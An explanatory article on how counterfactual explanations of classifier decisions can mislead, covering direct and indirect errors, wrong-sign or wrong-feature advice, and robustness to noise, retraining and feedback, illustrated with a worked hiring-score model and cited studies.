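# How counterfactual explanations mislead: direct errors, indirect errors and how to classify them

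## Counterfactual explanations and the two ways they can mislead

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a model's decision by describing a case in which the decision would have been different. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that it would have offered the loan if their annual income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) used this example to propose a new way of explaining automated decisions under European data protection law. The aim was to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without organisations having to describe the inside of a model, which may consist of millions of interacting numbers. Three years later, *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) reviewed 39 papers that proposed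 algorithms for generating such explanations.

Counterfactual explanations are appealing largely because they are short. The loan applicant hears only about income, although the bank's model probably used many other factors. An explanation this short can mislead in two ways. The advice may be bad, so that the applicant works on the wrong thing. Or the advice may be sound, but the applicant may still form false beliefs about everything the bank did not mention.

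### Features, models and decision boundaries

The models being explained are mostly classifiers, which use a list of a case's features to assign it to a class such as "approve" or "refuse". In an example from Verma and colleagues, Alice applies for a mortgage and the bank's classifier uses her income, credit score, education and age. If each feature is one dimension of a space, every possible applicant is a point in that space, and the classifier divides the space into regions. The decision boundary is the set of points where the decision changes. Alice's point is on the "refuse" side, and a counterfactual explanation describes a point on the "approve" side, preferably one close to hers.

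Real classifiers are hard to inspect by eye. Even the deliberately small neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained for one demonstration had 941 adjustable weights. A hiring model simple enough to work out on paper is more useful for seeing how explanations go wrong. It computes

$$\text{score} = 2E + M + 3\min(J, 2) - 12\,[E > 8]$$

where $E$ is years of experience, $M$ is the mark on a test and $J$ is years in the current job, of which only the first two count. The last term takes off 12 points if experience exceeds 8 years, as an employer might do who worries that very experienced people will soon leave. The model invites anyone with a score of 20 or more to an interview. Take an applicant with 3 years of experience, a mark of 6 and 2 years in the current job, who scores 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 and gets no invitation.

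| Case | Experience | Mark | Years in job | Score | Invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 3 | 6 | 2 | 18 | no |
| One more year of experience | 4 | 6 | 2 | 20 | yes |
| Two more marks | 3 | 8 | 2 | 20 | yes |
| One more year in the job | 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 | no |
| Six more years of experience | 9 | 6 | 2 | 18 | no |

The last row shows that increasing a single feature can cross the decision boundary more than once. When the mark is 6 and the time in the job is 2, the model invites people with 4 to 8 years of experience, refuses those with 9, and invites those with 10 or more.

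### The definition and the search

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement in two parts. The first part is that the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values. The second is that the model would have returned a different score if those variables had taken other specific values "and all other variables had remained constant". For the hiring applicant, the second part is that they would have received an invitation with 4 years of experience, the same mark and the same time in their current job.

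The clause about the other variables turns the explanation into a comparison between two inputs, which anyone with access to the model can check by running it twice. In real life, the other variables often change too. A person who gains a year of experience also gets a year older and may change jobs. Wachter and colleagues knew that they were treating the variables as independent, and they gave reasons. One use of a counterfactual is to help people spot mistakes in their own records, and a typing error in one field is independent of the other fields. They also thought that asking every organisation to build an accurate causal model and explain it to lay people would be extremely challenging and perhaps irrelevant.

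To find a counterfactual, they turned the usual training procedure around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights $w$ until the outputs fit. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f_w(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x_i, x')$$

Here $x_i$ is the actual person's list of features, and $x'$ is the altered list the search is looking for. $f_w(x')$ is the model's output for the altered list, and $y'$ is the output the person wanted. The squared term penalises missing that target. The second term, $d(x_i, x')$, is the distance between the two lists, and it penalises large changes. The number $\lambda$ sets how much missing the target matters relative to distance. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solved for $x'$, raised $\lambda$, and solved again until the output was close enough to the target.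 Because such a search can settle on a solution that is only locally best, they started it from several random points and kept the best result.

The hiring model shows why $\lambda$ has to grow. If the target score is 20 and experience is treated as continuous, the search for how many years $\delta$ to add minimises $\lambda(2 - 2\delta)^2 + \delta$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds one eighth, the minimum is at $\delta = 1 - 1/(8\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the search stops at 0.875 of a year and a score of 19.75, which is still a rejection. With $\lambda = 10$, the score is 19.975, which also fails. The result falls slightly short for every finite $\lambda$, so someone has to round it up or run the model on it before giving it as advice.

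The distance function matters at least as much, because it determines which features the explanation names. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features after dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies from person to person:

$$d(x_i, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_{i,k} - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

The distance above therefore treats a change in a widely varying feature as small. A worse choice of distance can produce impossible values, as it did in an experiment with a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. With a plain squared distance, the search gave race fractional and negative values. When race was restricted to its two permitted values, the search proposed a grade-point average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for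 another. With the distance above, the search left grade-point averages unchanged and changed the exam scores instead. For black students, it also changed race.

If distance is measured in units changed, so that a year counts the same as a mark, the hiring applicant's nearest counterfactual is one more year of experience, at a distance of 1. Two more marks on the test are at a distance of 2. Distance can instead be measured by dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation among past applicants. If this deviation is 1 year for experience and 4 marks for the test, the extra year is still at a distance of 1, but the two marks are now at 0.5. The explanation then switches from experience to the test, even though the model and the applicant have not changed.

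### Validity, closeness, sparsity and recourse

Researchers judge counterfactuals by several properties, the first of which is validity. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the desired decision at the altered feature values. For the hiring applicant, four years of experience is valid but 3.875 years is not.

Closeness, which many papers call proximity, means that the altered case differs little from the real one. If $10,000 more income would get Alice her mortgage, there is no point in telling her to earn $50,000 more. As *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on a software package for generating these explanations, points out, the two properties conflict because a case very close to the original tends to get a similar prediction, when the person wanted a different one.

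Sparsity means changing only a few features. *NICE* (2021), which presents another search algorithm, treats sparsity as a special kind of closeness, in which distance is the number of features that differ. It also reports the criticism that this measure is very rough. One more year and two more marks are equally sparse, since each changes a single feature. The usual argument for sparsity is that people find short explanations easier to understand. But the reader has to guess about every feature that a sparse explanation leaves out.

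None of these properties ensures that a person can act on the result. A counterfactual that makes Alice ten years younger may be valid, close and sparse. Recourse is a stricter notion, a change that a person can carry out and that turns an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Verma and colleagues note that the 2017 formulation did not take feasibility into account, but that later methods do, which has blurred the difference between counterfactuals and recourse. The difference still matters when deciding what an explanation is for. For example, a black student who learns that the model would have predicted a better grade for a white student has no recourse, but does have grounds for a complaint.

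### Directly and indirectly misleading explanations

The distinction between two kinds of misleading explanation comes from a survey published in a journal as *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz, 2025). The survey is mainly about matching explanation methods to their users, but section 4.3 of the 2024 preprint has a short passage on "good" and "bad" explanations. It covers the questions of what should count as misleading information and how to classify and recognise it. The preprint suggests that an explanation could be directly misleading if it recommends a change in the wrong direction or to the wrong feature, and indirectly misleading if it leads the user to incorrect conclusions about other features in their profile.

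The survey illustrates both kinds of error with a rejected job applicant who receives two explanations of how to do better in future. The first advises the applicant to raise their expected salary, which the survey calls a direct mistake. The second advises getting more job experience and more recommendations from past employers. This could be indirectly misleading, because the applicant may conclude that only their job experience needs work, when changing these features is one of many ways to change the output.

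The distinction already appears in Hashemi (2023), *Who wants what and how*, an earlier, single-author version of the three-author survey. It has the same two labels and the same applicant, with small differences in wording. The 2023 text explains that the salary advice is a mistake because the applicant should lower the figure. The 2024 text drops this reason but adds the remark about one way among many, which helps because it identifies what the applicant has overlooked.

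In both versions, the survey presents this division of misleading information as a question, gives the example, and calls for research. It does not test whether readers draw the mistaken conclusions it describes, or give a procedure for telling the two kinds apart in practice.

An applicant who reads the second explanation and concludes that more experience and more recommendations will be enough is right, provided the counterfactual is valid and the rest of the profile doesn't change. The hiring applicant is likewise right to think that one more year will be enough, but would be wrong to infer that a mark of 6 is satisfactory or that a better mark would not help, since two more marks would also bring an invitation. Wachter and colleagues warned of a closely related inference in 2017. They wrote that if a counterfactual leaves a protected attribute such as race unchanged, this is no evidence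 that the attribute was irrelevant to the decision, since a counterfactual reveals only some of the things on which the decision depends. Their law school network, for example, depended on race, yet the counterfactuals for white students never mentioned it.

### What "wrong" means

The definition of a directly misleading explanation uses the word "wrong" twice but does not specify what makes a feature or a direction wrong. This is a problem because a valid counterfactual is always true of the model. Validity just means that the model gives the other decision at the stated values. If "with one more year of experience you would have been invited" is valid, it cannot be false about the hiring model, so a direct error has to come from something other than a false claim about the model.

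It may come from a search that returned an invalid result. The change of 0.875 years above is a mild case, because the feature and direction are right but the amount is too small.

Counterfactual explanations can also mislead because the model differs from the world. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) distinguish acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the real-world state that the model is meant to predict. Their example is a hospital that uses a model to estimate whether visitors without a recent test have Covid. Symptoms are among the inputs, so a counterfactual explanation may recommend getting rid of them, which a visitor can do with cough drops. The model then lets the visitor in, but any infection remains. An earlier paper, *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019),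 calls this kind of response gaming and reserves "improvement" for responses that cause a positive change in the real outcome.

This gives two standards for judging advice. Advice meets the model standard if it changes the model's decision, and the world standard if it improves the real outcome that the model predicts. Suppose the hiring model is meant to predict how well people will do the job. An applicant who gains two marks by practising old test papers gets the invitation, so the advice to raise the mark meets the model standard. But the advice fails the world standard if the practice hasn't made the applicant any better at the job.

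The salary advice in the survey shows why the choice of standard matters. If the employer's model gives lower scores to people who ask for more money, "raise your expected salary" is invalid. But a model trained on past applicants might have learned that strong candidates ask for more, and might give higher scores to people who do. The advice would then be true of the model. It would still be poor advice by the world standard, because asking for more money does not make anyone more competent. The opposite advice would be no better, since asking for less does not either. The survey does not specify which kind of model the employer uses.

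The last source of direct errors is how the applicant carries out the advice. The definition holds all other variables constant, which the applicant may be unable to do. Suppose the applicant in the hiring example gets the extra year of experience by moving to another firm. Twelve months later, experience is 4 years and the mark is still 6, but time in the current job has dropped to 1 year. The score is 8 + 6 + 3 = 17, lower than before. The explanation was valid whether or not the applicant moved, but staying would have given a score of 20.

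The model may also change before the applicant reapplies. Verma and colleagues state that a counterfactual guarantees the desired outcome only if the classifier is still the same when the person applies again. Advice that invites gaming makes the classifier more likely to change. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens with credit scores. People open dummy credit card accounts to look more creditworthy, the model's predictions get worse, the lender retrains it, and the recommended change stops working. They observe that most recourse methods still don't account for whether a change improves the true outcome.

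The right standard depends on what the explanation is for. König and colleagues argue that someone who wants to contest a decision needs an explanation faithful to the model, including its flaws, while someone who wants to act on the explanation needs advice faithful to the underlying process. They also object on practical grounds to advice that only secures acceptance, because an organisation that promises to honour it commits itself to misclassifying people, and without a promise people may put in the effort and get nothing. This seems right for hospitals and lenders, but less obviously right for a rejected applicant who faces a bad model and needs the job. König and colleagues concede that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task.

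The model standard is also easier to apply, since checking the hiring advice against it takes one line of arithmetic. The world standard requires knowing whether another year of experience or a higher mark makes people better at the job, and the scoring formula contains no information about that. The method König and colleagues propose therefore needs causal knowledge as an input, at least a graph showing which features influence other features and the outcome.

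## Changes recommended in the wrong direction or the wrong amount

A counterfactual search looks for inputs close to the real one for which the model gives the other decision. The search doesn't use any knowledge of which way a feature ought to move, so it can work as intended and still return advice to change a feature in the wrong direction.

Suppose the hiring model scores an applicant with 9 years of experience, a mark of 6 and 2 years in the current job. The score is 18 + 6 + 6 − 12 = 18, a rejection. With one year less experience, the 12-point deduction disappears and the score is 28, so "With one year less experience you would have been invited" is valid, at a distance of 1. One year more is equally near and also valid, but its score of 20 is only just high enough. A search that breaks the tie in favour of the higher score returns the backward advice to have less experience. If the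 mark is 5, one year less gives 27, still an invitation, but one year more gives 19, a rejection. The nearest invitation with more experience is then two years away.

An applicant cannot lose a year of experience, so the backward counterfactual offers no recourse. At most, they could leave a job off the form, which would change only the record. But the counterfactual explains the decision fairly well, because it shows that the employer marks applicants down for long experience, which they may want to contest.

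Wachter and colleagues' definition allows for such cases. They modelled counterfactual explanations on statements about why a person S believes something, and noted that these statements describe only S's beliefs, "which need not reflect reality". Making a counterfactual explanation doesn't require knowing what causes what.

### Late payments and less exercise

The drop in the hiring model is deliberate, but the cause of backward advice is harder to find in published examples. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, tabulated what three methods recommended to one refused borrower from the "Give Me Some Credit" dataset. The features included three counts of late payments.

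| | 30–59 days late | 60–89 days late | Over 90 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The borrower | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Actionable recourse | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Greedy nearest-neighbour search | 2.77 | 0.25 | 4.08 |
| Search near real borrowers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Actionable recourse, a 2019 method for linear models, recommended one fewer late payment in the mildest band of lateness and two more in the next band. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this logically inconsistent and report a similar pattern in many of the recommendations. The greedy search made the same kind of mistake with fractional numbers of payments, and also recommended that the borrower hold −0.13 real-estate loans. Only the third method, which keeps its recommendations close to the records of real borrowers, gave plausible advice.

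The paper does not trace the error to its source, but the method narrows it down. As Hashemi and colleagues set it out, actionable recourse solves

$$\min_a\ \text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+a)=1,\ \ a\in A(x)$$

where $a$ is the change and $A(x)$ is the set of changes that the designer permits for this person. In a linear model every feature has a single weight. Raising a count that weighs against the borrower would push the score the wrong way and could not make the advice cheaper. A cost-minimising search has no reason to do it unless the model's weight on that count favours approval. Most probably, then, the model had learned the wrong sign.

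Correlated features can easily produce a wrong sign. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the correlations of two late-payment counts with default, and $r_{12}$ their correlation with each other. Ordinary least squares on standardised features gives the second count the weight

$$\beta_2=\frac{r_2-r_1r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2}$$

With invented but plausible values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, the weight is (0.3 − 0.4)/0.36, or about −0.28. Borrowers with more payments in the second band default more often, yet the model treats each such payment as lowering the risk, because the weight on the first count already accounts for more than its share of the risk. The model can still predict well, but reading the weight as advice would be absurd.

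The error may have arisen partly because actionable recourse measures the size of a change by how far it moves a person through the ranking of the population. If few borrowers are ever 60 to 89 days late, going from no such delays to two moves a person past very few others, so it counts as a small change.

*Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025), a paper on chatbots that deliver counterfactual explanations to patients, gives a medical example. A model rates a young, overweight patient as at high risk of diabetes, and the algorithm recommends less physical activity. Bhattacharya and colleagues blame algorithms that treat features as independent of each other. The case is an illustration, and nobody has measured how often such advice occurs.

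The independence assumption explains only why the search did not account for the weight a patient would probably gain by exercising less. Reducing exercise must also have lowered the predicted risk, at least for patients like this one. A model could learn such a pattern if doctors had prescribed exercise mainly to people already at high risk, or if the training data contained very few patients who were young, overweight and active.

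Advice to an unusual person may be wrong because the model had little data on similar people. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, argue that a model represents only the population its training data represents, so an explanation may be irrelevant where data are sparse. They propose withholding explanations when uncertainty from lack of data is high. If the hiring firm had only ever recruited three people with more than 8 years of experience, and all three soon resigned, a flexible model could have learned the same deduction from them.

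However, low uncertainty does not prove that the sign is right. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a linear classifier's predictions become more certain further from the decision boundary, even in regions with no training data.

### Sign constraints and their price

The obvious remedy is a sign constraint, which fixes the direction in which a feature may move. Designers can impose it on the search through the set $A(x)$. Sokol and colleagues give the standard example that age may only increase. Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed the debt ratio only to fall, but evidently left the late-payment counts free to rise. Constraining those counts too would have prevented the strange recommendation. Bhattacharya and colleagues favour rules that check the finished counterfactual. These rules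 require no change to the search, but they may leave no counterfactual to offer.

If the search in the hiring model may not reduce experience, the applicant with 9 years and a mark of 5 is told "two more years" instead of "one year less". This change is twice as large, but possible. The model still makes the deduction, but the applicant no longer learns about it. A constraint on the search thus helps people who want to act but hinders people who want to object. It also hinders the lender's own staff, because a recommendation to pay late can help them spot a faulty weight. It would help them to run the search without constraints before turning the constraints on for customers.

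Designers can also constrain the model so that its score never falls as experience rises. This prevents the backward advice, and it corrects a real error if the drop came from three unlucky recruits. If the drop is real, the constraint makes the model less accurate. To see by how much, suppose the hiring formula gives people's true suitability, and past applicants with a mark of 6 and 2 years in the job are spread equally across each level of experience from 3 to 12 years. The lower row gives the non-decreasing scores that best fit these applicants by least squares.

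| Years of experience | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Best non-decreasing score | 18 | 20 | 22 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 24 |

The constrained model wrongly invites people with 9 years. It also ranks someone with 12 years above someone with 8, even though the person with 8 is the best candidate. An employer who interviews everyone above the threshold may hardly notice, but one who interviews only the top few will pick the wrong people.

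In medicine, the right direction of change often depends on the patient. Losing weight is good for an overweight patient but bad for an underweight one, so a model whose output can only rise or only fall with weight will be wrong for some patients. Constraining the search is more flexible, because $A(x)$ can differ from patient to patient. But whoever writes the rules must know which patients need which rule, and that knowledge has to come from outside the model.

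### Too much

An applicant can also change a feature in the right direction but go too far. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists monotonicity among the assumptions behind counterfactual explanations. A model is monotonic if moving a feature further in the recommended direction never undoes the favourable decision. People take this for granted, assuming that a bank that would lend to someone earning £45,000 would also lend to the same person on £60,000.

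The hiring model breaks the assumption. The applicant with 3 years of experience, a mark of 6 and 2 years in the job needs one more year of experience. Suppose the applicant remembers only that the employer wanted more experience, and waits until they have 9 years to be safe. Their score is then 18, the same as it was at 3 years. The original explanation was valid, but the applicant treated 4 years as a minimum when it was one point in a range. Giving the range as "between 4 and 8 years" would have prevented the mistake without extra effort.

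American credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, but Barocas and colleagues note that these reasons often omit both the size and the direction of the change needed. Under the official interpretation, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If the employer in the hiring example wrote only "experience", the applicants with 3 and 9 years would receive identical explanations, although the model marks down only the one with 9 years for having too much.

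A precise amount can also be too large. Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who needs a higher income and waits for a pay rise. During the wait, the borrower's length of employment, which is also a feature in the model, increases, so a smaller rise than the explanation specifies would be enough. Suppose the hiring applicant has 3 years of experience, a mark of 6 and 1 year in the current job, for a score of 15. A search that can change only experience has to raise it to 6 years, which gives a score of 21. But an applicant who stays in the job for one more year will have 4 years of experience and 2 in the job, and will score 20, so the explanation overstates the wait by two years.

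### Too little

The more common fault is recommending too small a change, because the nearest counterfactual lies just past the decision boundary. The applicant who goes from 3 to 4 years of experience scores exactly 20. If the employer repeats the test and the applicant gets 5, the score drops to 19 and the applicant is still rejected despite the extra year.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, proved that this fragility is general. The change that gets a person accepted with the least effort will fail for some slightly different person within any margin of error, however small. The proof assumes that effort grows with the size of the change in a suitably regular way, and that any part of a permitted change is also permitted. It also makes a common assumption about how features cause one another, which holds automatically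 if no feature affects another.

If the smallest change that leads to acceptance ended well inside the acceptance region, a slightly smaller one would also work. So the smallest change ends on the boundary, and from there some tiny step always leads back to rejection.

They then tested linear models and neural networks on five datasets about bail, reoffending, income and credit, using an attack algorithm to search for the smallest alteration to a person's features that made the recommended action fail. On features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the alterations ranged from a hundredth down to a millionth. Age has a standard deviation of 13.6 years in the census dataset, so an alteration that fell entirely on age would be 50 days at the top of that range and 7 minutes at the bottom.

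Ordinary deviations from the advice are usually less harmful than an attack, which seeks out the worst direction. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022) tested random errors in carrying out the advice of four standard methods, on three datasets. On average, small changes reversed the favourable outcome up to 50% of the time, and the worst figure was 61%. We would expect a rate near one half if a person is on a locally flat boundary and equally likely to stray in any direction, because half of the directions lead back to rejection.

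The cure is to aim further inside, which raises the question of how far. For linear models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues derived an exact answer. If no feature influences another, protection against errors of up to $\epsilon$ amounts to ordinary recourse with a higher threshold:

$$b' = b + \lVert w\rVert^{*}\,\epsilon$$

Here $b$ is the real threshold, $w$ is the list of weights and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^{*}$ is a measure of their size that depends on how one measures the errors. If each feature may independently be off by up to $\epsilon$, this measure is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose the hiring applicant's experience and mark may each be one unit lower than planned, while the time in the job is certain. Protecting against these errors raises the threshold by 2 + 1 = 3 points to 23, so the applicant must plan for 6 years of experience instead of 4 and wait three years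 instead of one.

Sometimes no safe plan is within reach. An applicant with a mark of 2 and 2 years in the job needs 6 years of experience to score 20. If experience can end up one year off in either direction and the mark can come out one lower, a plan for 7 years may fail with a score of 19. A plan for 8 years survives a shortfall, but an extra year takes the applicant to 9 and triggers the deduction. The shortest plan that covers every case is 14 years. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proved that it is possible for nobody to have robust recourse even when everyone has recourse.

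### Retrained models and rival models

The applicant may follow the recommendation exactly and find that the model has changed. If next year's data change the weight of experience from 2 to 1.9, someone with 4 years of experience, a mark of 6 and 2 years in the job scores 19.6. With 5 years of experience, they would have scored 21.5.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed the first method designed against such updates and called it ROAR. It searches for the input that does best under the worst plausible update:

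$$\arg\min_{x''}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_{w+\delta}(x''),1\big)+\lambda\,c(x,x'')$$

The set $\Delta$ contains small shifts $\delta$ to the model's weights, $\ell$ penalises predictions that fall short of acceptance, and $c$ is the cost to the person. The algorithm alternates between finding the shift that most damages the current recommendation and adjusting the recommendation to withstand it.

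To test it, they trained one model on each original dataset and a second on changed data. The changed data were German credit records with coding errors corrected, Californian small-business loans from later years, and data from a different Portuguese secondary school. The results below are for logistic regression and measure the size of a recommended change by summing the changes in the features.

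| Change in the data | Method | Average cost | Valid for first model | Valid for second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected errors | Wachter and colleagues' search | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Corrected errors | Actionable recourse | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Corrected errors | ROAR | 3.13 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Later years | Wachter and colleagues' search | 3.57 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Later years | Actionable recourse | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
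| Later years | ROAR | 3.14 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Another school | Wachter and colleagues' search | 8.37 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Another school | Actionable recourse | 5.29 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Another school | ROAR | 10.88 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Nearly half of the standard recommendations stopped working after the credit records were corrected, even though the underlying facts had not changed. ROAR prevented most of these failures, but the changes it recommended were about three times as demanding.

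It is hard to tell from the table, though, how much more demanding changes must be to be robust. On the later loans, ROAR's changes were both less demanding and far more reliable than those found by the search of Wachter and colleagues, but actionable recourse's were less than half as demanding as ROAR's. Some of the differences must come from how well each algorithm searches, and Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may miss the best solution. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) gives an algorithm for the same formulation that finds the optimum for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression.

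ROAR was also less reliable with neural networks, which it approximates locally with a linear model. Even for the first network, only 78% of its recommendations worked on the corrected credit data.

Developers can also update a model without new data. They can often train several models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals, and the choice of which one to deploy may be close to arbitrary. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether advice computed for one such model would work for the others. They used two credit datasets and compared linear models and random forests whose error rates differed by no more than 0.05. In almost every comparison, advice that stayed close to the records of real, correctly approved borrowers was more likely to work for the other model than advice chosen to require the smallest changes. This makes sense, since good models tend to agree where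 there are many clear cases.

Such advice also took more effort to follow. They showed that, given a perfect description of the data, the total effort is less than twice that of the easiest advice. Real descriptions are imperfect, so the gap is likely to be wider in practice.

### Advice that undermines itself

These tests assume that applicants don't affect how the model is updated. But if many rejected applicants follow the same advice, they change the data on which the employer trains the next model. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study this feedback in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. Recourse is performatively valid if the people whom the old model would accept after they act are still accepted by the best model fitted to data that includes them, whatever their share of that data.

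Their running example resembles the dummy credit card accounts that Avasarala and colleagues described. A company that screens software engineers advises rejected applicants to be more active on the code-sharing site GitHub. Many install tools that generate commits automatically, so the next model ignores GitHub activity. ROAR would offer little protection here because it guards against small shifts in the model's weights, and this shift targets the feature that the advice named.

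The more surprising result is that good advice can undermine itself too. König and colleagues construct a case in which half of all applicants have a degree and 55% of those are qualified. The model accepts them all. It rejects only people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and advises them to get a degree. The degree really does help, and 18% of those who follow the advice become qualified, where none were before. But they remain weaker on average than the people who already had degrees, because they were rejected for a reason, and once they have a degree nothing in their record sets them apart. If they make up a fifth of the new data, the share of qualified people with this record falls to

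$$\frac{0.8\times0.5\times0.55+0.2\times0.18}{0.8\times0.5+0.2}\approx0.43$$

This is below the required half, so the new model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who never received any advice.

König and colleagues trace the problem to effect variables, features that reflect the outcome without causing it, as GitHub activity reflects skill. Advice can mislead when it involves changing such a feature, or when such a feature affects who receives which advice, as in the degree example. Under fairly common assumptions about the unobserved influences, the second case does no harm, so advice to change only causes remains valid.

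Their simulations support this. In a model of college admissions, they refitted the classifier on data, a third of which came from applicants who had followed the advice. Acceptance among those applicants dropped by nearly 80% for standard counterfactual explanations, but did not change for the improvement-focused method that König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup had proposed in 2022. The gap was this large partly because the researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, to bring out the difference between the methods.

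### Who pays for the margin

A safety margin against noise or retraining means more work for the applicant. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) studied who does that extra work. They tested three robust methods, including ROAR, on 39 datasets in 7,020 runs. Each run generated advice using one model, then checked it against a set of about equally good replacement models.

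Advice that remained valid more often tended to send people to regions where favourable outcomes clearly outnumber unfavourable ones, and these regions mostly reflect how the majority lives. In most settings, more reliable advice came with larger gaps between groups in the effort needed for recourse, with each group's effort weighted by how often the model rejects its members. Some methods recommended larger changes than were needed to reach maximum reliability. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that robust advice in hiring may favour formal degrees and unbroken careers over the routes that self-taught applicants take.

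The organisation could take on some of the burden by honouring its old advice, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object that granting a loan to someone who now looks likely to default may hurt the borrower as well as the bank. They would rather the organisation train the model to behave almost linearly around each person and rely more on features people can change. In their tests, this greatly increased the share of people with robust recourse. Accuracy did not fall on three of the five datasets and fell by up to 3% on the other two.

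Ganesh and colleagues propose that the organisation train several replacement models and deploy the one under which the most past advice still holds. If a randomly chosen replacement accepts a given person with probability $p$, then at least one of $k$ independent replacements accepts them with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p=0.5$, that is 75% with two models and 99.9% with ten. Real gains are smaller because the organisation has to use one model for everyone, and different replacements may accept different people. Even so, choosing among 10 or 100 models made more of the advice hold without making it harder to follow.

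A careful choice of model binds only the organisation that makes it. A job applicant who waits three years instead of one has something to show other employers, whereas one who relies on the first employer's choice of model has a good chance there but no particular advantage elsewhere.

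## Changes recommended to the wrong feature

A model that divides the credit between two correlated features can give one of them the wrong sign. It can also give weight to a feature that has no relation to the outcome. If the second late-payment count has no correlation with default ($r_2 = 0$), the formula for its weight reduces to $-r_1r_{12}/(1-r_{12}^2)$, which is nonzero if the two counts correlate with each other and the first correlates with default. Changing such a feature does not affect the outcome, so it is the wrong feature to recommend changing.

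### Features unrelated to the outcome

Suppose an employer gives applicants a timed test on a computer. The mark reflects how well someone would do the job, but fast typists also get through more questions. The employer also records typing speed, which has no bearing on this job and doesn't predict performance on its own. But if two applicants have the same mark, the slower typist is probably the better candidate, because typing speed contributed less to their mark. A good model therefore counts fast typing against an applicant, and a rejected applicant may receive a counterfactual explanation that they would have been invited if they had typed more slowly.

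Statisticians call a feature like typing speed a suppressor variable. It does not correlate with the outcome, but it improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what several explanation methods do with one. In terms of the typing example, their set-up is

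$$x_1 = z + \eta_1,\qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

where $x_1$ is the mark, $x_2$ is typing speed, and $z$ is 1 for suitable applicants and −1 for unsuitable ones, with equal numbers of each. The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are normally distributed with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$.

Given someone's typing speed, the best guess at the noise in their mark is $kx_2$, where $k = c\,s_1/s_2$. The best possible classifier subtracts this guess and invites people for whom $x_1 - kx_2$ is positive. The shortest straight route from a rejected applicant to the decision boundary runs at right angles to it, which means changing the features in proportion to their weights:

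$$\Delta = -\frac{x_1-kx_2}{1+k^2}\,(1,\,-k)$$

The change in typing speed is zero only if $k$ is zero, that is, if the two noise terms are uncorrelated. (The formula printed in the paper for the nearest point has an algebraic slip, but the conclusion is correct.)

Wilming and colleagues plot the case where $c$ is 0.8 and the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5, which makes $k$ about 1.01. An applicant with an average typing speed and a mark of −1, the average for unsuitable applicants, has a score of −1. The table gives this applicant's nearest counterfactual under three measures of distance.

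| Distance | Change in mark | Change in typing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | +0.49 | −0.50 |
| Sum of the changes | 0 | −0.99 |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation | +1.00 | 0 |

Wilming and colleagues used straight-line distance and concluded that a counterfactual always changes the suppressor. The last row is an exception because it uses the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended, which always selects the mark in this two-feature set-up. It does so because a typical difference in typing speed shifts the score by no more than the typical noise in the mark, whereas marks vary because of both noise and suitability. But if the employer doesn't allow retakes, the search can change only typing speed.

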